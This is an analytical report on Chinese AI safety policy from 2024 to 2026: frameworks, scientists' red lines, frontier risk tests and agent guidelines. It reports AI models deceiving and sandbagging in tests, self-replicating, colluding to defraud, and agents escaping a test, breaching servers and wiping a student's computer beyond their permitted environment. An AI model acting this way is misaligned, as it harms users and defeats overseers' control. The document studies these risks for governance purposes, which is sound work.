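People who favour strict controls often quote this remark, but it is also an argument for rapid development. Ding was rejecting the idea that safety and development conflict. He used "grey rhino", a Chinese policy term for a likely but neglected threat, to describe unchecked competition between countries, not a model escaping its developers. Concordia AI points out that top officials have rarely used the term and that its use in finance has gone along with concrete government action, so Ding's choice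 of words may have mattered to officials at home. At Davos he proposed a central role for the UN, like the one it had played in nuclear and biological governance, but he proposed no test for a model and no authority to stop one.

In February 2025 Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Politburo member, attended the Paris AI summit as Xi's special representative. China signed the closing statement, which mainly promoted AI development, while the United States and Britain did not. Zhang was more senior than China's delegate at Bletchley, even though the Paris agenda put less emphasis on safety, so the delegate's rank is a poor measure of China's concern about frontier risk.

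Xi's own views became clearer on 25 April, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session. Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for new laws and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk judged this much more specific than the plenum's wording and possibly the most forward-looking statement on AI safety that Xi had yet made. It also found the language close to that of documents the newly founded CnAISDA network had handed out in Paris two months earlier. The similarity is the best sign from this period that the ideas of the network's experts were reaching China's top leaders, though it does not prove that the experts supplied the phrases.

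Early warning and emergency response require someone to watch for signs of danger, decide when they are serious and act on them. The published account did not specify which ministry would do this or list the signs. It also did not show Xi using the term "loss of control" about AI. DigiChina's *Forum* on a later speech dates his first known use of the term in that sense to July 2026.

Most of the session was about developing and using AI. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, stressed self-reliance, practical applications and orderly development. Xi wanted better Chinese chips and software and more use of AI in scientific research. Xinhua's English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), likewise opened with mobilising national resources and putting applications first.

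Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April. Three months later he warned in public that AI controlling its own training would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He may have given the Politburo the same warning, but nobody has published the briefing.

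### The Shanghai speech and the Action Plan, July 2025

Zheng gave this warning at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening on 26 July. Li said that AI's risks were attracting wide attention and that humanity should always control AI. He also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. The official summary of his speech was similar to the previous year's and contained no new controls on developers. Concordia AI staff who heard the speech reported that it covered some of these topics in more depth than the summary, but the government did not publish the full remarks.

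The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, which had far more to offer on measures. It called for:

- risk assessments, targeted safeguards and emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more research on making models interpretable and safe
- ways to trace misuse
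- safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source communities

If governments carried all this out, a laboratory in Shanghai and one in California might use the same test of whether a model can help someone make bioweapons, and accept each other's results. Foreign experts could quickly learn of a dangerous incident in China. These controls would be substantial, but they would not require a licence to train or release a model, or give anyone the power to stop one.

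The Action Plan's weakness was that no Chinese ministry publicly took charge of carrying it out. It appeared under the conference's name, not as a direct act of the central government. Much of it also depends on other countries agreeing to take part, so Beijing could support every proposal without changing anything for its own companies.

At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Huo spoke at the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to be devoted to safety.

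### The drive to put AI everywhere

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI throughout society and the economy. The government wanted new kinds of smart device and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials could measure adoption and local governments could compete over it, but the plenum's safety system had no comparable numerical targets.

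Enthusiasm for AI had grown since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the day before Ding spoke at Davos. Leaders hoped AI would help with an ageing population, weak prices and competition with the United States. A strict check on frontier models would have delayed some of the companies the country was celebrating. It could also have restricted the open releases that were winning those companies users abroad.

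Lawmakers moved away from strict controls in the same period. The State Council had announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research". According to Concordia AI, however, the economic planners mentioned integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications for the first time that month. They also announced a new fund for emerging technologies.

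A government can pursue adoption and safety together, as Ding argued, and some safety work probably makes adoption easier, because hospitals and banks are more likely to buy systems they trust. This works best for failures that customers notice, such as a wrong diagnosis or a data leak. It works less well for rare disasters, because a company can sell a useful product for years without testing whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Controls on such dangers usually impose burdens now for a benefit that people may never see, and Chinese leaders did not impose them during these years.

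### Framework 2.0 adds a sudden leap, September 2025

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released the second edition of the framework on 15 September 2025, again under the CAC's guidance. Its acknowledged contributors include the main technical institutes close to the government, leading laboratories, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* even described it as a government draft (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). But the framework is a technical document that no company has to follow.

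The revised scenario added that AI might go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before gathering resources, copying itself and seeking power. This matters for policy because regulators have time to see a danger coming when progress is gradual, but after a leap they might learn little about the current system from tests it passed a month earlier. A government that took this seriously would want safeguards in place before a model showed any alarming behaviour, during training as well as at launch.

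| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Principle on control | None specifically on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Technical response | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
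| Grading | Grade AI systems by features, functions and uses | Five levels of risk, judged by use, intelligence and scale |
| Guidelines | Arranged by developer, provider and user | Arranged by stage of the life cycle |
| Open models | Promoted, with a warning about inherited flaws | Also a warning that criminals could train "malicious models" more easily |

The second edition's measures address the danger more directly. One is a circuit breaker, which cuts off a system when something goes badly wrong and could in principle apply to any system, not only one in a key sector. Under an appendix on trustworthy AI, people should make the final decision at critical stages. Geopolitechs compares the first edition to a declaration and the second, with more than 30 measures across the life cycle, to an instruction manual.

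Parts of the manual lack detail, though. Someone must decide when a situation is extreme enough to trigger a circuit breaker, and a capable model may already have copied itself elsewhere by then. For flaws that spread from open models, the drafters recommended only that assessment "should be strengthened", a response that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The risk grades have no legal effect until a regulator attaches one, so even the top level, "extremely serious", does not by itself trigger a ban or a licence requirement.

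Within ten days of the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. SESEC expected the new grades to lead to further national and industry standards (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025). On 22 September, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, these guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. A company could therefore follow them without preparing for the loss-of-control scenario that TC260 had just made more specific.

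Chinese commentators read the new principle as a response to threats to human survival. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, and called the shift towards human control a "major leap" in governance. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing wrote in another explainer that existential risks had now become a policy consideration. These were experts' interpretations of the text, but the CAC probably did not object to Wang's, since it published the commentary on its own site.

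### Real worry or diplomacy

These texts can be read as diplomacy. The clearest statements of 2023 were all made to foreign audiences, and Chinese officials regularly paired safety with complaints about export controls and exclusive groups of countries. TC260 presented its first framework as a way to implement Xi's Initiative and published an official English translation. Talk of shared danger also helps Beijing present itself as a responsible power and argue for a larger role for the UN, where it has more support than in groups led by Washington.

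The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, reads the same record more optimistically. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence of a consistent willingness to engage on global governance. Beijing does seem willing to talk, but this does not settle whether it would restrict its own developers, since a government can sincerely want an agreement mainly to restrain its rival.

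The domestic record is better evidence of worry. China didn't need to tell standards bodies to follow the Initiative, or plan a standard on loss of control, to impress foreigners. The CAC launched Framework 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was to meet the following week. At the UN, China promoted a different initiative, on spreading AI through other countries' economies. These choices strongly suggest that the loss-of-control scenario was not written mainly for foreign audiences. Sheehan and Singer conclude from the same facts that the framework was primarily a domestic document.

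Among the domestic texts, the plenum decision and the emergency plan came from high authorities but referred only to AI safety or security in general, which can cover leaked data and forbidden content. The frameworks explicitly mentioned AI seizing control but came from a standards committee. No domestic text published by the end of 2025 had a top leader describing runaway AI and ordering a particular body to prevent it.

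In a November 2025 report, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control and AI self-awareness "medium-low priority" because it judged them extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT also found that foreign evaluations tended to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focused more on compliance with domestic laws and values, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

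CAICT was more active on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two high risk and nine medium risk. Non-experts using plain requests obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts. At least one important state institute was therefore putting real effort into a frontier danger, though it chose one it could already measure.

The gap between experts and leaders showed again that month at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. A group of Chinese and foreign experts there proposed international emergency procedures that would include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions contained little about AI and nothing about its safety.

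On this evidence, the regulators' technical advisers were sincerely worried about loss of control, and the worry had reached the leadership in a vaguer form. Diplomacy affected where leaders spoke and what they asked of other countries, but it cannot easily explain the domestic standards work. Officials could also have been sincerely worried and still given the issue low priority. If they thought loss of control would be terrible but was still some way off, they might have written down the scenario and planned standards while pushing ahead with adoption, much as China did.

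In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supported both AI development and safety, but Concordia AI found that it created no binding obligations for developers. The legislature could have used the amendment to add a modest precaution, such as requiring the largest developers to report dangerous test results.

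## What scientists and law drafters proposed, 2024 and 2025

Outside experts were more specific about controls than the ministries and standards bodies. Between 2023 and 2025, scientists listed things that no AI system should be able to do, a state-backed laboratory published a method for deciding when a developer should stop, and law professors drafted laws that would require licenses for some kinds of AI development. Several of these people had close ties to the government, but none of the proposals had become binding by the end of 2025.

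### Five red lines in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West, along with some policy experts and company executives. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. The participants already wanted third-party audits of frontier developers and the shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an account from CHAI, Russell's research centre.

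They drew the lines themselves at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The 24 signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) agreed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
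- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are stricter than they look, because a system crosses them as soon as it can do these things, even if it never has. It crosses the line on power only if it acts to gain power. A test on an isolated computer could therefore show a developer that a model had crossed one of the first three lines, even though it had done no harm. The signatories probably wanted this, because testers can look for an ability before release.

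The signatories asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would have covered laboratory-only models, which China's filing system exempts. Governments would know which advanced systems existed in their countries and would have ways to stop dangerous ones from being distributed or operated.

Developers would have to show convincingly that a system would not cross the lines, using experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In 2024 nobody could prove this about a large language model, so in practice developers would have relied on experiments. The signatories also wanted companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

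Their most ambitious proposal was to have international auditors check whether each country's rules met a common standard, and to make access to global markets depend on the result. This is perhaps the measure Beijing is least likely to support, because it would have to let outsiders judge its laws.

The statement gave no figures for the thresholds, and neither did TC260's first framework, which came six months later and proposed registering systems above a certain capacity. The committee may have taken the idea from the scientists, but American and European officials had already written computing thresholds into their rules. It is even harder to argue that the scientists influenced the sentence on self-replication and deception in TC260's chatbot requirements, because the committee published those shortly before the Beijing meeting.

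### The Shanghai statement and present-day deception

At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists brought the burden of proof closer to a regulatory procedure. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require frontier developers to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. It also called for agreements on emergency preparedness and more research into how to verify the safety claims of companies and states.

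The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. Its hosts included the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger, but the signatories in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI read this change as a sign of greater urgency.

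According to IDAIS, the scientists asked governments to require developers to evaluate advanced models, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after deployment. They also asked countries to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. Finally, they asked researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards.

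The red lines had also changed, from a list in Beijing that included several abilities to one in Shanghai that covered actions an AI must never take. States may find it easier to agree on forbidden actions, since many harmless systems have some of the abilities that make those actions possible. But an inspector who waits for a forbidden action may see it too late, especially if the action is deception.

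The fifth meeting produced the April 2026 London warning about cyberattacks. The signatories also called on states to recognise biological misuse of AI as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

### How close the signatories stood to the government

No Chinese signatory in Beijing or Shanghai was a serving minister or regulator, but several had good access to people who were.

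| Signatory | Post | Beijing, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, former president of Baidu | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of the AI governance institute at Tsinghua | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Yes | Yes |
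| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Yes | No |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of the developer Zhipu, now Z.AI | Yes | No |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance | Yes | No |
| Wei Kai | Director of CAICT's AI institute | No | Yes |
| Hu Naying | Senior manager at CAICT's AI institute | No | Yes |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of the developer StepFun | No | Yes |

Xue has also chaired an expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. Fu left government years ago but still explains Chinese policy abroad. In Paris in February 2025, Fu told foreign experts that China had set up the CnAISDA network "with government support", according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). A serving official confirmed this five months later.

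The two people from CAICT are the most significant new signatories in Shanghai. They could use CAICT's testing and standards work to turn scientists' red lines into test questions. Both also hold posts in the industry alliance through which CAICT collects companies' voluntary safety commitments. Their signatures did not commit the industry ministry, and a few months later CAICT still rated loss of control a medium-low priority.

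Nobody from Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of China's most important developers of open models, signed in either city. The signatory lists are therefore better evidence of what senior academics thought than of what the industry would accept.

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists also presented the red lines to senior officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of support, because expressing enthusiasm does not commit officials to anything and the organisers had reason to describe the response favourably. In July 2025, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI points out that the official accounts of these meetings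 do not reveal which AI risks the participants discussed.

### From red lines to risk zones

The Beijing statement did not specify what a developer should do when a model comes close to a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI addressed this in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Concordia, as a co-author, describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed the Shanghai statement, so the framework and that statement are not independent proposals.

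The laboratory's approach goes back to 2024, when its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed an "AI-45° law", under which safety should improve at the same pace as capability, following a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Huo Fupeng of the NDRC praised the idea in July 2025 as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking. It would likely appeal to an economic planner because it calls for safety without requiring anyone to slow down. The zones that the laboratory based on the law set stricter requirements.

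A red line in the framework is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Developers judge how near a model is to these lines by examining three things together:

- the deployment environment, which is where the model runs and under what restrictions
- the threat source, which is the person, failure or AI behaviour that could set off the harm
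- the enabling capability, which is what the model can do that makes the harm possible

Suppose the goal is to prevent a cyberattack that shuts down a city's power grid, and a developer finds that its new model can discover an unknown software flaw and write working code to exploit it. A criminal has little chance of using the model if only a few of the company's engineers can reach it, on computers with no outside connection, but the same skill is much more dangerous if anyone can open an account. The developer therefore needs to consider who can use the model and what safeguards are in place, as well as its test scores.

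Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones by risk. In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model routinely, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

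This gives developers an instruction to stop, which neither the chatbot standard nor TC260's framework gave for dangerous capabilities. But each developer decides which zone its own model is in, and nobody can punish it for classifying the model as green.

### What the laboratory found in 18 models

The same report contains the laboratory's first tests of this method. The researchers chose 18 models available by 10 July 2025, of which 13 were open-weight and five proprietary. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The smallest had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest open-weight models had 685 billion. Some of the testing tools came from the British government's AI institute.

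| Risk area | What the model had to do, or what the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Break into servers to find a hidden string; get from analysing a flaw to working attack code unaided | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Find errors in laboratory protocols; answer or refuse questions on hazardous knowledge | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
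| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Stay honest under pressure; whether it deliberately underperformed in tests | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether it seemed to follow its assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
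| Self-replication | Set up a working copy of itself on another machine without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Collusion | Work with other AI agents to defraud people | No zone assigned |

The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion because it considered the risk systemic, meaning that nobody can judge it from a model's abilities alone. No model crossed a red line in any area.

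The researchers' biology and chemistry tests could not rule out that most models could help someone make a weapon. The tests did not show that the models could, and the researchers said that a stronger claim would require detailed study of how an attacker would proceed. A protocol test measures whether a model can spot a mistake in a written procedure. That ability would help a would-be attacker, who would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

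Shanghai AI Lab's cyber results look more reassuring than those of CAICT's later tests on coding models, but the two institutes measured different things. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, while CAICT tested whether it was too willing to help a non-expert. A model that cannot carry out an attack alone can still be dangerous if it is too willing to help.

The two sets of lines disagree on self-replication. The Beijing signatories said that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and help, while the laboratory's researchers treated some ability to do so as a reason for caution. Under a strict reading of the Beijing statement, the reasoning models in the yellow zone might already have reached a red line, or come very close to it.

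The researchers also noticed that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This is arguably the most important result, because it conflicts with the 45-degree law. By the end of 2026 all 18 models were well behind the frontier, so the zones are of little use for judging current systems.

### Later editions and the trouble with open models

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), on 15 February 2026. The researchers added harder cyber scenarios and tested whether models could persuade other models. They also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes unsafe as it adds to its own memory and tools. This could happen without retraining, even if the agent had passed every test at launch. The researchers also tested defences against these risks.

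The update assessed five of the seven areas. It left out collusion, as well as biology and chemistry, where the first report could offer the least reassurance. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the edition as an incremental update with more recent models and still lists all seven areas as part of the laboratory's approach. Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform. The headline of the platform's August 2026 update in Concordia's *AI Safety in China* said that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

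The two organisations later published a second edition of the framework. It sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Many of its safeguards depend on the developer still controlling the model. In the yellow zone, a developer is supposed to check who its users are, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and watch where people use it. None of this works once anyone can download the parameters. This was a problem from the start, because developers had already openly released 13 of the 18 models tested in 2025, including every Chinese one.

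Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The November 2026 document is a joint work by Concordia and Z.AI, which itself publishes open models.

| Zone | Original framework, 2025 | Open-weight version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with monitoring | Full release, if altered versions would also be acceptably safe |
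| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, or access only for vetted users or through the developer's own service |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend release; if the model is already out, rely on defences elsewhere |

The main change is that testers should assess the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded attacker could make from the released model, because a few harmful training examples can undo its safety training. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The paper adds a fourth consideration, society's ability to withstand the harm, so a model that was unacceptable to release might become acceptable after hospitals and power companies improve their defences.

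They recommend removing hazardous material before training, since an attacker cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Even this safeguard is incomplete, because someone can later supply the missing information through a search tool.

The authors do not extend this stricter treatment to loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse than closed release. That seems debatable, because even if an open model is no more likely to act against its users, the developer cannot switch off the copies if it does.

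### Two drafts of an AI law

The zones are not binding, so a developer that disliked its result could still release the model. Legal scholars were working on duties that the state could enforce. In August 2023, three months after the government announced plans for an AI law, a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published a model law. The model law came from a CASS research project on AI ethics review, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), which Concordia AI organised.

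The model law's main control is a "negative list", which in Chinese economic policy usually means a list of restricted activities, with everything else left comparatively free. According to DigiChina's summary, the CASS draft would require developers to get a permit for certain kinds of AI development on the list. The draft would also create a National AI Office, require human control, and make developers of foundation models (general models that others build products on) publish social responsibility reports.

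A permit for development would come much earlier than the CAC's filing. Officials could in principle refuse to let a company develop a dangerous model, even one meant only for use in its own laboratory. But only AI on the regulator's list would need a permit. If the list included medical devices and credit scoring but not frontier models, a company could train a frontier model without one.

A second group published a draft in March 2024. CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues), identifies the drafters as Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, academics from other universities, and Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT. Cheng's role linked the draft to the industry ministry, but it was a scholars' proposal, not a ministry bill.

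This group relied less on prior approval. Its draft puts special duties on "critical AI", a category that includes systems in critical infrastructure and foundation models above certain levels of computing power, parameters or use. A frontier model could therefore qualify by size, whatever its purpose. Size is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to danger, since a small model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a large one.

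The scholars' proposal also specified when developers, providers or users would be liable for misuse, and would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. The copyright provision would benefit industry considerably, so a general AI law need not consist only of restrictions.

Under the CASS draft, a company planning a model with strong hacking skills might have to wait for a permit before starting, if the regulator had listed such work. Under the scholars' draft, it could go ahead but would take on extra duties once the model qualified as critical. Requiring a permit offers more protection against an accident during training, but officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

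### Why the general law stalled

Supporters of a general law had a strong legal argument, since no ministry could by itself attach heavy penalties to a licence. The CASS drafters also wanted a single AI office to keep several agencies from regulating the same technology differently. Companies might also prefer a single regulator, even a demanding one.

Critics argued that a broad AI law could slow the industry and become outdated before it took effect, and that it would overlap with existing rules on data and personal information. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which China had already used for self-driving cars and financial AI. Authorities run local pilot projects, then use what they learn to write national standards. Legislators who fear holding back Chinese companies can use this method to regulate one product at a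 time.

Pilots work well when failures are small and visible. If a self-driving taxi keeps braking for no reason in one district, officials can fix the rules before other cities adopt them. Officials can't run that kind of local trial for a model that helps someone design a pathogen or spreads copies of itself. The incremental approach is therefore convincing for most uses of AI but weak for the few dangers covered by the scientists' red lines. A narrow law on frontier models could have partly satisfied both sides, but both drafts were broader.

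Official plans became more cautious about an AI law. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans listed an AI bill for eventual submission to the legislature. Its 2025 plan no longer named the bill and referred more generally to advancing legislation for AI's healthy development. The legislature had already scaled back to legislative research in March 2025. Legal 500 notes that AI legislation was still in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but this did not commit anyone to a vote.

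The Cybersecurity Law's new AI article filled a small part of the gap because, in Legal 500's interpretation, it gives later AI regulations a statutory basis.

Stalled legislation can be revived years later. According to DigiChina, another CASS scholar, Zhou Hanhua, led a team that drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office. The effort faltered, and China did not pass such a law until 2021. No official draft of an AI law had appeared by the end of 2025, though scholars were still producing new drafts in October 2026, shortly before the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation.

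## Agent rules, Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech and the first serious incidents, January to August 2026

China had no general AI law in prospect at the start of 2026, so officials dealt with AI risk through plans and policy guidance. Over the next eight months, "loss of control" came to refer to a present problem. Regulators used the term for products on sale, and Xi Jinping used it in a speech. During the same period, agents built by an American developer escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers.

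### Sandboxes and triggers in the five-year plan

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan sets China's economic and social goals for 2026 to 2030. It encourages innovation in AI agents, according to Xinhua. Its two ideas for regulating new technologies are sandboxes and trigger-based supervision.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tries out a new product on a limited scale and officials relax some of the usual rules, so that both sides learn what goes wrong before the product spreads. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer environment, which a regulatory sandbox does not require and which a laboratory can set up for a model without telling any regulator.

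Under trigger-based supervision (触发式监管), officials mostly leave a new business alone until something goes wrong, such as an accident, a serious complaint or the breach of a stated limit. They then investigate and step in. This saves companies and inspectors a lot of routine checking, which suits a government that wants new industries to grow quickly.

For a frontier model, the value of this method depends almost entirely on what triggers it. Officials could intervene before release if the trigger is a test result, such as a model completing a hacking task that earlier models failed, but they would intervene only after the damage if it is an accident. A test trigger would resemble the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines, but backed by a regulator. However, someone would have to run the test and report the result, and in early 2026 Chinese developers had no general duty to do either for dangerous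 abilities.

A regulatory sandbox could help with this by letting officials see a system before its public release. In September, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gave regulatory sandboxes their own section.

### The agent guidelines of May 2026

An open-source agent called OpenClaw became a craze in China early in 2026. The share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to survey data cited by Xinhua. Some agents already do consequential work. At a factory site in Nanjing, the telecoms company ZTE uses more than 80 agents to plan production, track orders and decide where boxes go.

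On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued "implementation opinions" on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists four areas of work: technical foundations, safety, applications and the wider industry. The ministries named 19 uses they want to encourage, in fields from scientific research to public services. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) treats the document as a step towards Beijing's plan to integrate AI widely by 2027, and the CAC presented it similarly.

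In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official from the agency explained the reasons for the guidelines. The official said that agents act with great autonomy and hold extensive permissions, which creates risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控). Loss of control here seems to mean that an agent on a phone or a company server does something its user never wanted, whereas in TC260's frameworks it had meant an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power.

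Under the narrower meaning of "loss of control", regulators can observe misbehaving agents, count the cases and write a standard about them, which they cannot easily do for a struggle for control of the world. But the narrower meaning also lets a ministry report progress on "loss of control" without addressing the scenario that worried TC260.

#### Detect, intervene, block, recover

The best-known passage of the guidelines concerns the abilities to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. At a computing conference in October, Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described an incident that shows what these abilities involve. One of Xu's students asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw in an isolated environment, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and all the data on the machine disappeared, according to Li Xinling (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*.

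| Ability | What it would have meant for the student |
|---|---|
| Discover | Software notices that the agent is working on the wrong machine |
| Intervene | The agent has to pause and ask the student |
| Block | The computer cuts off the agent's access |
| Recover | The student restores the files from a backup |

Software would have to manage the first three within seconds, because the student could hardly have reacted in time. Recovery works for deleted files if a backup exists, but not for stolen data, and it would not work for a model whose parameters had been copied outside the developer's systems.

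The guidelines call for software that detects abnormal behaviour, to improve the ability to discover, intervene, block and recover. In the bilingual version from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, this comes in a passage about better tools for building agents. The ministries did not specify which companies must have such software or by when, so the passage is closer to a research goal than a duty. The Straits Times reported that the guidelines require developers to improve these four abilities, which is stronger than the Chinese text.

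#### The user's final say

The guidelines are firmer about who makes decisions. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a summary of Caixin's reporting, describes three tiers: decisions only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For example, an agent planning a business trip might be free to compare flights, need approval to pay for one, and be barred from signing a contract with the hotel. Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and to make the final decision, and the agent may not exceed its authorisation.

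This is sensible consumer protection, but it suits ordinary failures better than frontier dangers. Leaving the final decision to the user protects nobody if the user is a criminal who wants to attack a hospital. An agent on a long task may also take thousands of small steps, so there may be no single moment when a person could meaningfully say no.

Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, told the same October conference that agents work mainly through natural language, which is too ambiguous for setting precise limits. Wei worried that agents were clever but naive and very easily misled, not that they were malicious (Li).

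#### What the guidelines bind

The guidelines are "implementation opinions", which rank below a departmental rule and so cannot set penalties. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads them as a supporting document for the AI Plus initiative, written mainly for governments, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies that need to know how to run pilots. Wang expects narrow laws on typical risks to follow (*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*).

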